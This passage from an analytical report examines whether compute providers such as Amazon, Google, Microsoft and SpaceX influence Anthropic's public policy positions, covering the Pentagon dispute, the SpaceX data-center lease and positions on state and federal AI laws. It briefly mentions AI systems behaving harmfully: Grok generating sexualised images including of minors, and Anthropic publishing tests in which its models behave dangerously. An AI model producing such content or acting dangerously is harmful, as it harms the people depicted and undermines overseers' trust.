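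Microsoft's brief also addressed the two limits, agreeing that AI should not conduct mass surveillance inside the United States. On weapons, Microsoft opposed only letting machines start a war without human control. Anthropic's limit is broader because it would also rule out lethal autonomous weapons in a war that people had already started. Microsoft presented its position as supported by the law and shared by the government, so it was hardly defying the Pentagon.

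Trade associations filed the briefs supporting Anthropic that some news reports credited to Google, Amazon and Apple. TechNet, a technology lobby group, filed one in the Washington case with three similar associations, which together represent hundreds of companies. They argued that the Pentagon had turned a contract dispute into a threat to the whole system of government purchasing. Their announcement names no member company. Associations of government contractors made similar arguments in California.

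TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) lists two lawyers who had also worked on Microsoft's brief. Law firms often represent several clients with the same interest, so the overlap doesn't show that Microsoft was behind TechNet's brief. Membership of an association also doesn't show that Google or Amazon approved the text. Neither company appears to have filed a brief in its own name. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies did file one, warning that the government's action would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI.

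Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude. In early March, each told reporters that Claude would remain available to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic sold far more through their marketplaces in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Amazon and Google also signed much larger compute contracts with Anthropic in April, while one of the two designations was still in force.

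### Protection for Anthropic, or for the providers' own contracts?

The providers' actions let Anthropic fight the government in court for months without losing the servers it needed to stay in business. The April contracts are better evidence of the providers' commitment than any brief, because Amazon and Google were tying more of their future revenue to a company that the Pentagon had called a security risk. Lin's injunction had made this safer for them by then, but a provider badly frightened of the government would probably have waited for the courts to finish.

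But Microsoft's brief mostly concerned its own interests. Microsoft described the costs to contractors at length but did not argue that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which was one of Anthropic's main claims. It accepted that Claude might eventually have to leave military systems and asked for time to arrange an orderly transition. A company that cared only about its own contracts could have written almost all of the brief. The main exception is the passage on surveillance and war, which Microsoft did not need in order to ask for a delay.

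Under the formal designation, cloud providers could still legally sell Claude to civilian customers, and doing so was very profitable. Anthropic's two limits also did the providers little harm, because the limits applied only to Claude and a provider could offer the military a different model. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A provider that sells its own models to the Pentagon would presumably have to accept the wording that Anthropic refused, regardless of what the provider had written in a brief.

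Ownership doesn't explain the pattern well. Amazon and Google have much larger stakes in Anthropic than Microsoft does, so if they had mainly been protecting their investments, they should have been the first to file. They may have lobbied officials in private, or preferred to let trade associations risk annoying the Pentagon. Either would suggest that they were being careful about what they said to a powerful customer, much as a lab might be careful with its cloud provider.

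Both explanations can be true, since Microsoft helped Anthropic by defending its own contracts. But they lead to different expectations about a dispute in which helping would be expensive. If Anthropic campaigned for a law that would cost Microsoft several billion dollars, Microsoft would have no contracts to protect by taking Anthropic's side and good reason to want the campaign to stop. Nothing the providers did in 2026 suggests that they would support Anthropic in that case.

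No provider is publicly known to have given up military business for Anthropic's sake or refused an instruction to remove Claude from a Pentagon contract. Either would be much stronger evidence. The September ruling makes such instructions more likely, so supporting Anthropic may yet cost the providers more.

Anthropic would also have fewer legal defenses against a cloud provider than it had against the Pentagon. It won in California largely because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing speech, but the amendment doesn't apply to private companies. If a provider delayed new capacity because it disliked Anthropic's views, Anthropic would have to rely on its contract or on competition law.

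### Political risk and Anthropic's later advocacy

Besides the Pentagon's action, another part of the US government placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in 2026 and lifted them in June. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists the return of such controls as a risk.

In the same documents, Anthropic warns investors that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It thinks it could face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment than its competitors in government contracts or visa decisions for its staff. Some of this had already happened, and Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, and the company's total revenue grew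 quickly over the same period.

Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue. Amodei had called for a slower pace of AI development in September, while the Pentagon case was still in the courts. The dispute did not silence the company on AI safety in general, though the company may have left some things unsaid. A less wealthy lab might have given in by the February deadline.

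Anthropic also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. An investigation of those deals would give officials another way to pressure the lab through its suppliers. Unlike Hegseth's ban on contractors, an investigation would have a clear legal basis. A provider could respond by quietly scaling back its next contract with Anthropic.

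## Case report: Anthropic's lease of SpaceX data centers

Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented computing power from SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic's AI evil three months earlier. SpaceX also owns a rival lab, xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which it acquired in February. Musk expected to hold about 82.4 percent of SpaceX's votes after its June share sale, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so other shareholders could do little to stop him from punishing a customer he disliked. If any provider used compute to influence what a lab says, SpaceX would be a likely candidate.

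### Why the two companies made a deal

Anthropic was short of compute that spring. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth. Customers kept running into usage limits. On May 6, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would lease all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic immediately relaxed some of the limits.

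Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Technical problems may have been another reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Such problems matter less for answering customers' questions, which was Anthropic's main use for the site.

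Two weeks later Anthropic added capacity at Colossus 2. On the same day SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totaled the payments in its headline but also noted that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

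### How long the lease lasts

On May 28 Musk contradicted the idea of a three-year deal, writing on X that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He described a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* quotes him as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

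The prospectus and Musk's post are mostly consistent. May 2029 was the latest date the payments could run to, while Musk was describing the shortest time the lease could last. SpaceX amended its prospectus on June 1 to add that neither side could give notice during the first three months. With 90 days' notice after that, the earliest exit would come after about 180 days. Read literally, Musk's post would put it three months later, so he was probably counting the notice period twice.

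SpaceX had reason to emphasize the deal's importance, since a contract worth $45 billion would impress investors. But it also had reason to play down its dependence on the deal. On May 29, the US securities regulator had asked whether SpaceX should file the contracts publicly, which it would have to do if its business substantially depended on them. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's reply that the right to leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement". SpaceX also said it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them itself.

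Anthropic's October filing describes a larger deal with a later exit. The table uses Cape Fear Advisors' dates for when each agreement could end.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
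| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and the end of May 2027 |
| Total if it runs to full term | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |

Anthropic is therefore not firmly committed to paying most of the $120.5 billion. If all the capacity arrives in December and Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, it would owe at most about $19 billion from then until the end of May. SpaceX is equally free to leave, but the later dates protect Anthropic more than the June terms did, because SpaceX could have given notice in August under those terms and now has to wait until January.

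### The reported right to take the compute back

Many accounts of the deal say that SpaceX can reclaim its chips if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The claim comes from Musk, who wrote on X just after the announcement. He said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to ensure that their AI was good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the next part, in which Musk reserved the "right to reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

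Within days, press coverage had started to make this sound like a contract term. Fortune (2026) discussed it under the heading "The kill-switch clause", but noted that the press release did not mention it and that the contract might not either. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) wrote that the contract "allegedly includes" a humanity clause. No report appears to have a source for the clause other than Musk's post.

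No filed contract is known to contain such a clause either. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the agreements, and the termination terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings mention only the notice period. Those summaries could omit an unpublished clause. But a clause that let a rival switch off this much of Anthropic's compute without warning would matter to anyone buying Anthropic's shares, and the company's lawyers would have had good reason to disclose it.

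Musk didn't say what would count as harming humanity or who would decide. Willison presumed Musk himself would decide, and called the condition "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic. If the contract has no such clause, Musk could still order a shutdown, but a court might have to decide whether SpaceX had broken the contract. As in Parler's case, the court might not restore the service while it decides.

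Once the non-cancellable periods end, SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice for any reason, without having to show that anyone has harmed humanity. Even if the harm condition is binding, it would mainly let SpaceX act sooner, so the ordinary notice clause probably gives SpaceX more practical power over Anthropic.

The condition concerns what Anthropic's models do, so on any normal reading, campaigning for a safety law would not trigger it. But it could discourage openness about dangerous model behavior. Anthropic publishes tests in which its own models behave dangerously, and a provider looking for an excuse to invoke the condition could cite them. A lab that took Musk's post seriously might describe an incident more cautiously, or later, even if it kept lobbying as before. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

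### What Musk and Anthropic said about each other

In February 2026, Musk wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization" and asked whether any company was more hypocritical. He also called its AI "misanthropic and evil" in a post (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). On May 6, the day of the announcement, he said he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed. He said those he met "cared a great deal about doing the right thing" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*).

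The meetings may have changed Musk's mind, but he had other reasons to be polite. SpaceX was about to ask investors for $75 billion, and xAI had lost $6.36 billion the year before, according to NDTV (2026). A large customer made the AI business look better. Musk was also suing OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

By November Musk was mocking Anthropic again. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports a sarcastic remark about Anthropic possibly building the superintelligence it fears. The remark was much milder than his posts in February. Still, if depending on a partner's money were enough to keep someone quiet, Musk should have become more careful, because SpaceX was earning far more from Anthropic in November than in May. But he had less to lose than most people in his position, because the share sale was over, he controlled the company, and Anthropic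 could not give notice until January.

Anthropic's statements about xAI are more relevant here, because Anthropic is the customer. People at the company criticised xAI's safety practices before the deal. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that xAI had been reckless to release Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing. In early 2026 Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, and regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations (Euronews, 2026). In his essay that January, Amodei wrote that some AI companies had been disturbingly negligent about the sexualisation of children, and that he doubted they would handle more serious dangers well. He did not name xAI, but most readers would have made the connection.

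When the companies expanded the agreement on May 20, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, thanked Musk and his team on X for "helping us find good homes for the Claudes", according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Most companies would thank a new supplier, so the post is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would still criticise xAI.

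Since May, Anthropic has made no criticism of xAI as well known as those two earlier remarks, but this is weak evidence of restraint. If such remarks came at random about twice a year, a six-month gap would occur more than a third of the time. One of the two came from an employee speaking for himself. Amodei made the other without naming xAI, before Anthropic rented anything from SpaceX, which suggests that he already preferred not to attack competitors by name.

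A better test would compare Anthropic staff's public criticism of xAI with their criticism of labs that don't supply Anthropic, such as OpenAI and Meta. If they kept criticising those labs' safety practices but said nothing about equally serious failures at xAI, the lease would be a more convincing explanation for their silence. Another large Grok scandal would make the comparison easier.

### Why short notice gives SpaceX leverage

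Amazon has a contract with Anthropic that runs to April 2036. If Amazon wanted to cut off the agreed capacity next year because it disliked Anthropic's politics, it would have to break the contract or find a breach by Anthropic. It could expect a lawsuit in which its managers would have to explain their reasons under oath. SpaceX, by contrast, will be able from January to give written notice to end its first agreement with Anthropic without stating a reason. Anthropic would have no claim for damages and might never find out whether its public statements influenced the decision.

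Ninety days is also very little time to replace a data center. Anthropic will wait more than a year for the first chips at its Nscale site. It spent an average of about $1.5 billion a month on all its compute in the first half of 2026, and at full delivery it will pay SpaceX alone twice that. Another provider might have a few spare buildings, but probably not enough to replace all the SpaceX capacity in three months.

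SpaceX could benefit from the clause without ending the lease. If it asked Anthropic to pay more or to stay silent on a bill, Anthropic would know it had only a few months of guaranteed supply left.

The clause gives Anthropic some leverage too, because it can leave as easily as SpaceX can. The chip shortage makes the right to leave worth more to SpaceX, though it would favour the customer if there were plenty of spare chips. SpaceX's influence should therefore be greatest if the shortage continues past January and March 2027, when the two non-cancellable periods end. If fear of losing this capacity restrains Anthropic, it should become more careful about SpaceX's interests around those dates, unless the companies first agree to extend the periods again.

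### How much SpaceX depends on the rent

Losing Anthropic as a customer would now hurt SpaceX badly. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, up from 19.5 percent in the second quarter. Bloomberg reported in October that the customer was Anthropic, and the amount is consistent with Anthropic's rent, which was rising from $1.25 billion a month towards $3.1 billion.

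The share is likely to grow. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Google has a separate contract to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026. If both customers paid the full rate and the rest of SpaceX's business stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would account for about 43 percent of revenue and the two together for about 56 percent. This is consistent with *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports that the two customers now bring in more than half of the company's money.

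In June SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily replace Anthropic. It had a legal reason to say so, and the rent was then well under half of the $3.1 billion a month due at full delivery. A tenant willing to pay that much would be harder to find. SpaceX has also reportedly had trouble with Colossus 1, so it may not want all the chips for itself. Musk has suggested that renting out compute might earn SpaceX more than developing new AI capabilities. If he believes that, SpaceX has more reason to keep Anthropic, its largest tenant, rather than take the chips back for Grok.

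Because the two companies depend on each other, SpaceX is unlikely to evict Anthropic suddenly over something it says about AI policy. That dependence protects Anthropic less from a tougher negotiation over the next contract, where SpaceX would risk only the extra business. On November 18 Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of compute, though IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) points out that Anthropic has announced no such order. SpaceX had only 1.7 gigawatts in total at the end of September. If it built another 10 for Anthropic, it would have enormous bills and few other customers large enough to cover them, and Anthropic would be even less able to replace SpaceX within 90 days.

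## Public positions: laws on which labs and their cloud providers disagreed

Anthropic has publicly disagreed with its cloud providers over AI laws several times since 2024, most clearly when it opposed a federal measure for which Amazon, Google and Microsoft were reportedly lobbying. These disputes are the most direct evidence that a lab can disagree publicly with the companies that supply its compute. They are weaker evidence that a lab would do so over a law that would cost its provider a lot of money, because most of the bills targeted AI developers rather than cloud companies.

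### Who took which side

Google appears in the table both as a lab and as a provider. A dash doesn't mean that the company stayed silent.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California safety bill (August 2024) | Qualified support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Member of TechNet, which opposed it | Officially neutral | Opposed |
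| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (May to July 2025) | Against the ban | For (press reports) | For (press reports) | For (press reports) | For (press reports) | For (press reports) |
| SB 53, California transparency law (September 2025) | Endorsed | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Member of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed it | Member of the Chamber of Progress | – | – |
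| RAISE Act, New York safety law (June to December 2025) | No official position at first; supportive once signed | Supportive once signed | – | – | – | – |
| Independent evaluators, Massachusetts (2026) | Apparently for | Apparently against | Apparently against | – | – | – |

The source for Google's position on SB 1047 is a legislative committee's analysis, which Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* summarises. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely (2024), for *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. Amazon's position is the hardest to establish, because the evidence in each case is either an association's stance or unnamed sources.

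The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the three companies disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic was presumably the company in favour, since it had been calling for outside evaluators.

### California's SB 1047: what Anthropic asked for and what it got

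State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them before any harm occurred if their precautions were inadequate.

The bill would also have required cloud companies to charge uniform prices and check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of compute. Under the bill, California would have set up a public cloud, CalCompute, which The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes as an alternative to the few large providers.

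On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if lawmakers changed it substantially. It argued that because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, the state should let each developer write its own safety plan and hold the developer liable if a weak plan contributed to an actual catastrophe. Anthropic promised its support if lawmakers made all the changes it requested, and said it might support the bill if they made only some.

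The table compares the amendments Wiener announced on August 15 with Anthropic's main requests. It draws on Calvin's list in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and on Anthropic's later letter to the governor. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

| Anthropic's request | Result | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no penalties before harm occurs | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk, though a court could still order a developer to act earlier | AI developers |
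| No new state agency | Agency dropped; an existing one took over its main tasks | AI developers |
| No uniform pricing for compute and AI models | Dropped | Cloud providers, and labs with large discounts |
| No identity checks by cloud companies | Checks stayed in the bill | Cloud providers |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Not granted | AI developers |
| Narrower whistleblower protections | A small change for contractors | AI developers |

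Most of these requests served Anthropic's own interests as a developer. Even the pricing request did, although it also helped cloud companies. A uniform price schedule might have ended the compute discounts that the FTC later described, and the rule would also have limited how Anthropic priced its own models.

Anthropic's request to remove the identity checks suggests deference to the providers more strongly, since the checks would have put little burden on Anthropic. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with the safety of developers. But this was one of more than a dozen requests, and Anthropic did not insist on it. It also did not ask lawmakers to remove CalCompute, a public cloud that would have competed with its providers, though CalCompute was small and hardly a threat to them.

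On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) listed the identity checks among the bill's unresolved problems but called the burden of these provisions manageable. Amodei set out the bill's advantages and drawbacks but did not ask Newsom to sign it. On the same day OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September.

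Anthropic's July letter disappointed people who had expected the lab to welcome the bill. Lovely pointed out that investments like Google's and Amazon's can affect a company's priorities. He quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had said in 2023 that corporations' incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

The August letter counts against the idea that Google or Amazon decided Anthropic's position. Lawmakers had granted only some of Anthropic's requests, so it could have withheld its support without contradicting its earlier statements. Instead, it supported the bill more than any other major lab that rented its compute did, while Google continued to oppose the bill.

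### The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a provision to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. By the end of the month Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the bill, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025).

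In the New York Times on June 5, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. Quartz reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to set a national transparency standard instead.

Two weeks later the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt the ban. But Chip Pickering, who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, had openly lobbied for it on behalf of members that include all four companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Microsoft's head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, also warned publicly that fifty states might adopt fifty conflicting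 approaches to AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quotes him and notes that most companies left the public argument to their associations.

The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

Amazon and Google were then Anthropic's main suppliers of compute and major investors in the company. Anthropic still opposed a measure that both reportedly wanted, arguing against it first in private meetings with lawmakers and then in a national newspaper. There is no sign that any provider punished Anthropic for this, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed large new compute contracts with it within a year.

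But the providers had little reason to retaliate. After a 99 to 1 vote, nobody could plausibly blame Anthropic for the result, and Albergotti had predicted that its lobbying wouldn't make much difference. Amodei had also criticised the measure rather than the companies behind it. He most annoyed White House officials, who complained about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of former Biden administration staff.

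It is also unclear how much the ban's defeat cost the cloud companies. State AI laws mostly regulate those who develop or use models, so they affect a provider's cloud business mainly by slowing AI adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated in November 2025 that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through taxes on the growth from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. If the association is right that state laws slow adoption, Anthropic opposed the ban even though those laws reduce its own sales too.

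### Chip exports, where the supplier is Nvidia

Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from companies such as Microsoft and SpaceX. Nvidia loses sales when the United States restricts chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic has supported for years.

Nvidia and Anthropic were already arguing in public before Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025. In April 2025, Anthropic published a statement that supported export controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused the company of telling tall tales. In January 2026, two months after the deal, Amodei said in an interview at Davos that letting China buy more advanced Nvidia chips would be a big mistake, and compared it to supplying North Korea with nuclear arms.

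Anthropic also reported lobbying on export controls in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), and again a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block some chip sales to China. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a topic in a disclosure does not show whether a company supported or opposed a measure, but Amodei's public statements leave little doubt about Anthropic's position.

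Nvidia's money therefore doesn't seem to have softened Anthropic's criticism. But Anthropic's cloud providers had no reason to object, and some wanted similar rules. The press reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly, and Amazon privately, supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are easier for Amazon and Microsoft to buy, and for Anthropic to rent. Nvidia also could not easily have cut off Anthropic without refusing chips to some of its biggest customers.

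Export controls are a better test because they can hurt cloud companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip exports to most of the world and restricted how much computing power American cloud companies could install abroad. Anthropic supported the rule with some changes, while Microsoft asked the new Trump administration to relax it. But Microsoft was not yet one of Anthropic's providers, so Anthropic had less to lose by disagreeing with it.

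The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, an Anthropic adviser who had helped design the Biden rule, opposed the new policy, according to Albergotti. Clark was more cautious in public. He said the United States would want data centers in many countries but would have to look closely at the security of those in countries that had not been close allies. He may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the White House, whose officials had made the deal and were already annoyed with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft both planned to build in the region, but they seem a less likely reason for his caution.

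### Lobbying, donations and trade associations

Anthropic spends less on lobbying than its largest cloud providers, but the gap has narrowed. In the third quarter of 2025 it spent $1 million on federal lobbying, compared with $4.4 million by Amazon, $3.6 million by Google and $2 million by Microsoft, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A year later Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including taxes, music licensing and satellites in Amazon's case, so they don't show how much each company spent on AI safety.

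Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. That is more than four times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2025 to September 2026. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost to a fellow Democrat, who benefited from attacks on Bores by Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI.

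In that race, Anthropic was spending against a rival lab's allies, so the donations show that it was willing to pay for safety advocacy, but not necessarily to confront a cloud provider. The cloud companies have mostly given money in other ways. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each donated $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, according to SOMO's *The United States*. Such gifts may buy goodwill on many subjects, including contracts and tariffs, so they are weak evidence of a donor's position on any particular AI bill.

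A lab can end up funding opposition to a bill it supports through its trade association. In August 2024 TechNet was campaigning against SB 1047, and its members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta. Through its membership, Anthropic was therefore helping to pay for opposition to a bill that Amodei told the governor was probably worth having. Transformer notes that members don't necessarily agree with all of an association's positions.

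Something similar may have happened with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, saying that powerful AI would develop whether or not Washington had agreed on national rules. TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If Anthropic was still a member, it was again paying an association that disagreed with it. If associations were an important source of restraint, one would expect membership to stop a lab from supporting such bills, but Anthropic supported both in its own name.

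Leaving TechNet would also have had a downside. The group supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon in 2026, and a lab that expects to need allies has good reason to tolerate some disagreement with them.

Labs and providers may also hire the same lobbyists. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, had 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked for outside firms and represented at least two of the six, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. A lobbyist who works for both Anthropic and Microsoft would have a reason to discourage Anthropic from attacking Microsoft. Disclosures could show who these lobbyists are, but not what advice they gave.

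### Did Anthropic soften its positions after the large deals?

If dependence restrained Anthropic, its advocacy should have weakened during or after the large compute deals of November 2025 to April 2026.

Most of the evidence points the other way. Before the deals, Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047, opposed the ban and endorsed SB 53. Afterwards it welcomed New York's RAISE Act, gave $40 million to a group that supports regulation, and disagreed with Google over the Massachusetts proposal. The disagreement with Google is the most useful evidence, because Anthropic's minimum payments to Google had by then reached tens of billions of dollars and Google itself would have to follow the Massachusetts rule.

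Anthropic's lobbying spending roughly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its revenue grew about twelvefold, to around $17 billion a quarter, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. As a share of revenue, its lobbying spending fell by more than four-fifths. This is weak evidence of restraint, since a company's need for lobbyists doesn't grow in proportion to its sales.

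The clearest case of a possible retreat came in October 2026, when the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to a small number of congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces comments from Charlie Bullock, who was less harsh than other critics and called Anthropic's draft reasonable. He thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but much weaker on the government's power to write new rules and to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

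Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly wanted in 2025. Anthropic had said since 2024 that it would accept such an override in exchange for a strong federal standard, and in 2025 it objected to an override without one, so the draft was not necessarily a concession to those companies. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as that kind of trade. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation. thezvi replied that the draft's federal standard was not nearly strong enough to justify the trade.

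Anthropic also had its own reason to prefer weaker emergency powers. The Pentagon had tried to punish it earlier that year, and Bullock noted that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse those powers. thezvi suspected instead that Anthropic was protecting its business from enforcement. Neither explanation requires pressure from a cloud provider.

Anthropic promised within days of the leak to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could still regulate independent evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down its models. Safety advocates evidently got Anthropic to publicly change its position, whatever its cloud providers thought of the first version. On November 19, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive,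 so Congress may not accept a broad override of state laws anyway.

This comparison also assumes that Anthropic became more dependent as its contracts grew. But Anthropic added several suppliers over the same period, so its dependence on Google or Amazon alone may have fallen. If so, it would have had less reason to hold back, and stronger advocacy would be unsurprising.

### Labs that rent and labs that own

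The labs' positions do not divide neatly by who owns the compute.

| Lab | Compute | SB 1047 | Later position on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rented | Qualified support | Opposed the ten-year ban; endorsed SB 53 |
| OpenAI | Rented | Opposed | Reportedly supported the ban |
| Google DeepMind | Owned by its parent | Google opposed unless amended | Google reportedly supported the ban |
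| Meta | Mostly owned | Opposed | Reportedly supported the ban |
| xAI | Mostly its own data centers from late 2024 | Elon Musk supported it | Sued over Colorado's AI law in 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing power from cloud companies, yet they took opposite sides on SB 1047 and the federal ban. Dependence on cloud companies alone can't explain that difference, but which companies each lab depends on might. In 2024, OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft for cloud computing, while Anthropic used Amazon and Google.

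OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Microsoft, its only cloud provider, was officially neutral. Microsoft may have been happy for others to oppose the bill, since it belonged to associations that did. But OpenAI could have stayed neutral too if it had only wanted to avoid displeasing Microsoft. OpenAI's own business interests are a simpler explanation for its opposition, because the bill would have applied directly to its models and it had reason to prefer one national law to fifty state laws. Its call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 is consistent with that preference.

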